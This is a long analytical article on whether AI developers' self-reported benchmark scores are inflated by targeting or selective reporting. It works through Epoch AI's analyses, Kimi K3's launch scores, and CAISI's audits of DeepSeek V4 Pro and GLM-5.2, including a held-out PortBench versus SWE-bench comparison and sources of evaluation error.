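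Ho and colleagues avoided models heavily optimized for one benchmark, such as the many agent setups built for SWE-bench Verified, because these would have distorted the estimates of general ability. That is sensible for their main purpose, but it keeps some of the clearest cases of targeting out of the data, which makes the test for targeting less sensitive. Epoch AI had also run three of the nine reported benchmarks itself with consistent settings, so developers could not have raised those scores by choosing a favorable harness or prompt.

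Nearly all of these problems make the gap too small, but the mismatch in subjects could push it either way. A company that invests in programming because customers pay for it will do relatively well on the reported group, which has three programming benchmarks, even if it has not tuned its models to any of them. The test therefore provides only weak evidence about whether developers optimize for the benchmarks they report, and this would be true even if the gap had been significant. Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, so a larger version of the test, with labels for each developer, should be feasible.

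### How uneven models are anyway

A gap between reported and unreported benchmarks is suspicious only if it is larger than the ordinary variation in a model's scores. The fit by Ho and colleagues gives a measure of this variation. Its average squared error was 0.0098, so a model's actual score on a benchmark typically differed from the predicted score by about ten percentage points.

An outsider who compares one reported benchmark with one unreported benchmark is comparing two such misses. If the misses are independent, the gap between them will typically be about 14 points. The table shows how the typical gap changes with more benchmarks, using twice that gap as the point where a result begins to stand out.

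| Benchmarks compared | Typical ordinary gap | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reported, 1 unreported | 14 points | 28 points |
| 4 reported, 3 unreported | 8 points | 15 points |
| 9 reported, 10 unreported | 5 points | 9 points |

The middle row is the most realistic, because the 179 models in the study had only about seven scores each. A few models will exceed the table's threshold by chance, so someone who searches all 179 for the largest gap needs a higher one. But the ten-point miss includes luck, differences in how people ran the tests and any targeting, so it somewhat overstates how uneven models are when developers don't target benchmarks.

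These thresholds apply to benchmarks that measure different things. A rebuilt test set can justify a much lower threshold because it covers the same subject as the original, so a drop of six or eight points on GSM1k deserved attention.

The misses are also not independent, because models from one developer tend to share strengths, as the Gemini models did on GeoBench. Greg Burnham measured such patterns in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains.

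The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and of similar size, so it represents general ability. The second captured much less, and a comparison with random data suggested that it was only borderline significant. A model scores high on the second component by doing well on benchmarks with positive weights and badly on those with negative weights. The table also gives Ho and colleagues' label for each of the benchmarks with the largest weights.

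| Benchmark | Weight in the second component | Reported by any of the eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company (simulated office work) | 0.42 | No |
| OSUniverse (operating a computer) | 0.37 | No |
| VideoMME (understanding video) | −0.35 | Yes |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 0.35 | Yes |
| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 | No |
| VPCT (physics from pictures) | −0.28 | No |
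| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | −0.26 | Yes |

The five highest-ranking models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Targeting probably doesn't explain the Claude models' strength, because three of the four benchmarks with positive weights had not been reported by any developer in the study. Their strength looks more like real skill at long tasks on a computer. As Burnham notes, this matches public beliefs about Anthropic's priorities.

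This skill would distort a comparison of reported with unreported benchmarks and lead to unjustified conclusions about optimization. On these seven benchmarks, a model with the Claude pattern would look stronger on the unreported ones, as if its developer had optimized less than others. A model with the opposite pattern would look stronger on VideoMME and FrontierMath, which developers report, as if it had been optimized for them.

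The pattern is somewhat uncertain because many models had not been tested on every benchmark. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make a developer's models look more alike than they are. It included only models with at least eight scores.

Epoch AI's analysis also raises the question of why general ability explains so much. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives scores on very different tests, so a developer that raises it improves at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers invest in all of them. In a deep world, real progress should also appear on unreported benchmarks, so a large gap would be good evidence of targeting. In a contingent world, a company could make real progress in mathematics and programming but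 not in games or visual physics, so large gaps would be normal. Burnham considers the Claude pattern a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence.

Burnham suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether scores on it still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what a model has trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. He also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly get more attention. SimpleBench, an unreported benchmark, is an example, since its makers present it as a test on which people without special training outscore leading models. If independent benchmarks often become known because top models do badly on them, leading models will look weaker on unreported tests even if their developers did not target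 the reported ones.

Estimates of each model's overall ability are also uncertain. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On this scale, the average gap of 0.12 units is worth about three points. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 148.4 to 151.9, and its interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. A three-point difference between two estimates of the same model's ability would therefore be ordinary for GPT-5.1 and hardly noticeable for Qwen3-Max.

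### Kimi K3 on its developer's benchmarks and on others

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares those scores with results from elsewhere. The last row of the table is scaling01's own calculation, not an official Epoch AI score.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result |
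|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the leading American models |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | First |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model |
| Preliminary estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 155.5 points; 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leading American models |

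On the benchmarks Moonshot reports, K3 looks about equal to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. On FrontierMath, K3 is behind a model from the previous December. One would expect this pattern if Moonshot had optimized for the benchmarks it reports.

The choice of subjects explains much of it, though. Of the 35 benchmarks, 12 test agents, 12 test vision, eight test coding and only three test reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 points out that the list has nothing on advanced mathematics, long documents or cybersecurity. If K3 is good at agent tasks and weaker at mathematics, both its wins on Moonshot's list and its FrontierMath result could be accurate. Moonshot may have left mathematics out because K3 did badly there. That would be selective reporting, but it would not make any of the 35 scores too high.

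Artificial Analysis tests models independently, and its index placed K3 well above earlier Chinese flagships such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3's strong results are therefore unlikely to come only from how Moonshot ran its own tests. The ranking is weaker evidence against training toward the tests, because many developers also target the index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and scaling01 suggests that developers can raise scores on such visible tests through reinforcement learning.

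Before Epoch AI's first results arrived, the same newsletter's author had used other models to work out how scores on the Artificial Analysis index relate to scores on the Epoch index. This relationship predicted an Epoch score of 158.3 for K3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The estimate from individual benchmarks was 155.5, which is 2.8 points lower but inside the interval. K3 therefore did somewhat better on the Artificial Analysis index than its Epoch estimate would suggest, but gaps of this size are common among other models.

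That comparison also has weaknesses. If other developers optimize for the Artificial Analysis index too, the relationship used to make the prediction already reflects their targeting. The estimate of 155.5 relies on a few benchmarks, some reported by Moonshot, and gives considerable weight to mathematics through AIME and two parts of FrontierMath. A model weak in mathematics would score low on this set even if its developer had not optimized for anything else.

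The estimated lag is not unusual either. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. K3's estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months is near the short end of that range, which fits a strong model whose launch table showed its best subjects. FrontierMath measures an ability that Moonshot's list mostly leaves out, so new agent and vision tasks that Moonshot did not choose would be a better test of whether K3's reported scores are too high.

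## Government audits of developers' own scores

Outsiders who judged Kimi K3 had to rely on public benchmarks and scores published by other organizations. A government evaluator can run all the models itself and add tests that no developer has seen. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did both for two Chinese models and compared the results with the developers' claims.

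### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's technical report presents its open-weight model V4 Pro as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old when CAISI (2026) published its evaluation in May. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and three American models.

| Test | Withheld from developers? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
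|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research questions) | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |
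| Three school mathematics tests, average | No | 98% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

These figures give some support to DeepSeek's claim to be level with Opus 4.6. Counting the mathematics tests separately, DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, though by five points at most. Opus 4.6 won the other five, leading by 14 to 17 points on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests. A developer could therefore show either a tie or a clear loss, depending on whether it reported mostly science and mathematics or mostly the other subjects.

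CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score. This is some evidence that DeepSeek reported its results accurately, and suggests that the six-month disagreement comes mainly from which tests each side used. CAISI reports only that the model did better on DeepSeek's selection of tests than on CAISI's, and doesn't accuse DeepSeek of training on benchmarks.

### How CAISI turned nine tests into one date

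CAISI used a simpler item response model than Ho and colleagues did. It gives each task its own difficulty but has no slope, so it assumes that extra ability helps equally on every kind of task. CAISI fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones not in the table, then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. To express a lag in months, CAISI looked for the American model with a similar ability and checked its release date.

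The fit gave equal weight to five subject areas, and to the benchmarks within each area. If it had used only the nine tests in the table, the hacking and ARC-AGI-2 tests would each have had a fifth of the weight, because each is the only test in its area, and PortBench would have had a tenth. Together, these three tests, where DeepSeek trails most, would have had half the total weight.

The mathematics tests had the same nominal weight as the other subjects but much less influence, because all four models scored 90% or more on all three tests and GPT-5.5 solved every problem on one. By a rough calculation from the table, a small advantage in mathematics, DeepSeek's best subject, would add only about 4% of its size to the model's estimated overall ability, compared with about 29% for a small advantage in abstract reasoning. Harder problems would show whether DeepSeek really matches the American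 models in mathematics or whether these tests are too easy to reveal a difference.

Item response theory may not fit AI data well. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were built for human testing, while AI data typically has fewer test-takers, far more questions and abilities that may be clustered. With 35 models, CAISI had at most 35 results from which to estimate each task's difficulty. In *New Report*, NIST announces a publication, written partly by CAISI, on the broader problem of using statistical models to make benchmark results more valid.

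CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. An evaluator who runs 30 tests can produce almost any lag by choosing which nine to publish. CAISI's claim has some support, since the May report refers readers to a September 2025 evaluation for descriptions of five of its nine tests. The three tests on which DeepSeek trails most are among the four that needed new descriptions. That is not suspicious in itself, because new tests are usually harder and show differences that old ones no longer can.

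The commitment doesn't cover the report's most striking chart. Half of the chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, on which V4 Pro looks level with the leading models, and the other half shows tests from CAISI's set on which V4 Pro lags. CAISI discloses this in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the chart could miss that both halves were selected. The eight-month estimate uses all the tests and doesn't depend on the chart.

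### The same drop in an American model

Only two of the nine tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were what CAISI calls held-out and uncontaminated. The hacking test comes from a public training platform, and CAISI described it as public in a later report. ARC-AGI-2 has no public counterpart in the table, so software engineering is the only subject with both a withheld test and a well-known public one.

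For PortBench, CAISI asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, then uses hidden tests to check whether the new version behaves correctly. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. The wider gap on secret questions is a reason to suspect that DeepSeek was optimized for SWE-bench Verified.

A difference in differences with more reference models points to the opposite conclusion. The table adds three models from CAISI's July report and gives each model's drop in score from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench, calculated from more precise scores where CAISI published them.

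| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in log-odds | Excess over GPT-5.5's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 1.48 | 1.29 |

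DeepSeek has an excess of about 1.1 relative to GPT-5.5, but this is not strong evidence of targeting because other models have similar excesses. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, has an excess of about 1.2, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 has 1.3. Chance would typically move these figures by about 0.3, so DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 all have a real excess over GPT-5.5, but the differences among the four could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 lost unusually little on PortBench, almost nothing, so nearly every other model looks targeted when compared with it.

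GPT-5.4 mini is a particularly good reference because it nearly ties with DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified, so a difference in slope or difficulty can't explain a gap between them on PortBench. The gap there is small, at 44% against 41%. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for a cost comparison, partly because it did not do significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks. The near tie on public tests is therefore unsurprising, but that choice did not guarantee a near tie on PortBench.

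So the drop on PortBench is not evidence that DeepSeek optimized for SWE-bench Verified more than OpenAI did for its small model. DeepSeek may still have targeted the benchmark, because this comparison can't detect targeting if both developers did it equally.

PortBench may also have a steeper slope, since a benchmark's slope is flatter when its tasks vary widely in difficulty. If a model solves 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 10% of the hard half, it averages 50%. Tripling its odds on every task raises the two halves to 96% and 25%, but the average to only 61%. SWE-bench Verified probably works like this at high scores, because models that solve its easy tasks still fail its faulty ones.

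The faulty tasks could greatly affect this comparison. OpenAI's audit implied a practical limit of about 84% on SWE-bench Verified. If that limit applies to both models, GPT-5.5's 81% and DeepSeek's 74% mean they solved 96% and 88% of the fairly solvable tasks. The gap between them on SWE-bench Verified then grows from 0.4 to 1.3 in log-odds, and the extra gap on PortBench shrinks from 1.1 to 0.2. The limit can't be as low as 84% for every model, since CAISI measured 87% for Opus 4.8 and 90% for Mythos Preview. With a limit of 92%, most of the extra gap remains, at about 0.9. An analyst would need the results for individual tasks to determine how much of the extra gap the faulty tasks explain.

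PortBench's unit of measurement is another obstacle, because a score is the share of hidden tests that the rewritten program passes, not the share of tasks solved. A score of 44% could come from many half-working programs or from a mix of perfect and useless ones. A single mistake in reading the program's input could make it fail every test, while a mistake in a rare option might make it fail only one. The item response model treats each answer as right or wrong, and neither report explains how CAISI handled partial scores. Log-odds calculated from these shares, including those in the table, allow a rough comparison but do not measure ability precisely.

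Finally, the two tests measure different skills. A SWE-bench task typically requires a small change to a large Python project, while PortBench requires a complete program that reproduces the behaviour of another. A model can be good at finding a bug and bad at sustaining a long piece of work, so the gap could reflect a difference in capabilities. Although the PortBench result can't show why the gap exists, it is good evidence of porting skill, and someone who needs software ported should still strongly prefer GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek.

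### Z.ai's claim about coding

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, it called the model the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and described its capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, presents these claims alongside CAISI's own results. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below the 60% CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

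This coding claim failed on the public test as well as the withheld one. In CAISI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, the public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, against 87.1% for Opus 4.8 and 79% for Opus 4.6. In log-odds, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about 0.8 on both tests, so the withheld test adds no evidence in this comparison that GLM-5.2 was optimized for the public one. A modest amount of optimization could still go undetected, because chance moves the figure by about 0.3.

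The result depends heavily on the reference model. GLM-5.2's excess drop on PortBench is 1.3 if the reference is GPT-5.5, 0.5 if it is Opus 4.6, and zero if it is Opus 4.8. Someone using CAISI's figures correctly could therefore accuse Z.ai by choosing GPT-5.5 or defend it by choosing Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a natural choice because Z.ai named it in its announcement, but Anthropic may have invested more than other companies in tasks like those of SWE-bench.

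Z.ai and CAISI probably disagree on the public test because they ran it differently. Z.ai compared models at roughly equal token counts, while CAISI gave every model the same maximum budget, which efficient models can finish within but others may not. Both approaches are valid, but Z.ai's measures what a model achieves with a given amount of computation, while CAISI's measures what it achieves within a fixed limit.

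CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Some of the apparent drop in the Chinese lag, from eight months to six between the reports, may come from changes to CAISI's tests. The July set dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and added a hacking test, ExploitBench.

### How the setup moves the scores

Running every model in the same way removes only some sources of error. CAISI ran its agent tests with a basic agent from Inspect, an evaluation package from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It allowed each model 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the hacking test. Output tokens counted in full towards the limit, new input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators',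 probably because of its instructions, agent software and token limits.

Epoch AI found that agent software alone can move SWE-bench Verified scores by 11 to 15 points. DeepSeek's deficit to GPT-5.5 on that test is 7 points, so software could explain it even if both models use the same setup, because the software may suit one developer's models better than another's. The 34-point deficit on PortBench is more than twice as large as the effect Epoch AI found. Poorly suited software could explain all of it only if the effect were much greater on long tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, which is possible but untested.

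Small details of a prompt can matter as much. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. A fall from 98% to 91% is 1.6 in log-odds, more than any excess in the table. An evaluator who left out the prompt could have reported a large gap in mathematics unrelated to the models' ability.

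In earlier runs of SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave agents internet access so they could install software, but this also let them look up the later, corrected code.

To prevent errors of this kind, CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it rented, with the settings their developers recommend. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version, and it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that compression had not seriously degraded the model. These checks make a broken installation unlikely, but they don't show that the agent software suited the models, since GPQA and AIME only require a model to answer questions.

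CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is sensible for measuring ability, but the public versions may refuse some of the tasks. A customer reading the hacking scores would be comparing an open-weight model they can download with American versions they can't get.

CAISI's 32% cyber figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May is partly a prediction. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used the item response model to estimate the rest. The figure therefore can't be independent evidence that the model's fit is right, and it would not reflect a weakness that V4 Pro had only on the challenges CAISI didn't run.

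### Secret tests and an interested evaluator

Keeping a test private makes it harder for developers to tune their models to it, but also prevents outsiders from checking it for faults. CAISI built PortBench, runs it and scores it, and outsiders can't check the tasks or the marking. In May it promised a detailed description, but the July report explains the scoring in a short paragraph and publishes no tasks. OpenAI's audits found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because people could read the tasks, and PortBench may also contain faults. ARC-AGI-2 is easier to check because its organizer is a separate body that scores many of the same models, although CAISI averages the results differently from the official score.

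The tasks are also not equally secret from all developers. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, so their developers learn nothing about the tasks. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it sends the questions outside its own systems each time. Nothing suggests that either company has used them. But if the same tasks stay in use for years, only the American developers would have a chance to see them, and the test would become less reliable for comparing countries.

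The strongest public doubts about CAISI concern its motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the center probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI shows a widening gap between the United States and China, while the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows a roughly constant one. Critics can also point to how CAISI's 2025 evaluation was framed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned of risks to American national security and presented DeepSeek's growing use as a related concern.

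The comparison with Artificial Analysis is less damaging than it seems, because many developers target that index. A gap that stays constant on visible tests and widens on withheld ones could arise because Chinese developers optimize more for the visible ones, or because CAISI happened to choose subjects in which American companies were pulling ahead. The trend lines alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

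CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and called both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 the most capable models of their kind. Political incentives don't clearly favor reporting a large gap or a small one. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian's article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, describes people in Washington who want a larger lead before they accept any slowdown in American development. Someone in that debate could use a large measured gap to argue that the US has room to slow down, or a small one to argue for tighter export controls. Qian adds that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind.

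Both reports cite claims the developers had already published but include no reply from them, so readers don't learn whether DeepSeek would dispute the token limits or whether Z.ai would propose a different agent.

### Checks from other evaluators

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. This roughly agrees with CAISI, which had matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. If national bias explained CAISI's results, evaluators elsewhere should find a much smaller lag. UK AISI did see the gap shrinking, from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its work covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't test CAISI's results in other subjects.

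The two institutes then assessed Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August, found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete, K3 averaged 17 steps and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

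This report can't show whether Moonshot's own scores were inflated, because Moonshot's announcement included no cybersecurity benchmarks to compare with. The institutes estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, a public test, and they disclose that this makes the estimate less certain. Scores can also drift within a single organization. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this report, against 21.4% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, a small difference but about twice what chance would typically produce.

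A private company's test gave a very different result from CAISI's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the Israeli firm A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws, so that no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM 5.3 found 86%. Five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did no better than GLM 5.3. The test doesn't contradict CAISI's result, because it used newer Chinese models, included no Anthropic models, and ran the models inside the firm's own four-agent system. But it does show that Chinese models don't always do much worse on unseen questions.

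Estimates of the overall gap between US and Chinese AI still vary widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The two figures are hard to compare because a ceiling effect can shrink a percentage gap. The Tom's Hardware article also reports that a recent change in the tests behind the Artificial Analysis index moved Chinese models slightly further behind.

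Epoch AI, an independent organization, relies largely on public benchmarks that it selects itself, and it estimated that a leading Chinese model lagged by about six or seven months. This suggests that secret questions are not needed to reach a figure close to CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek, although the two estimates cover different models. The comparison fits the view that DeepSeek's two-month figure owed more to the choice of subjects tested than to scores that were too high on any one test.
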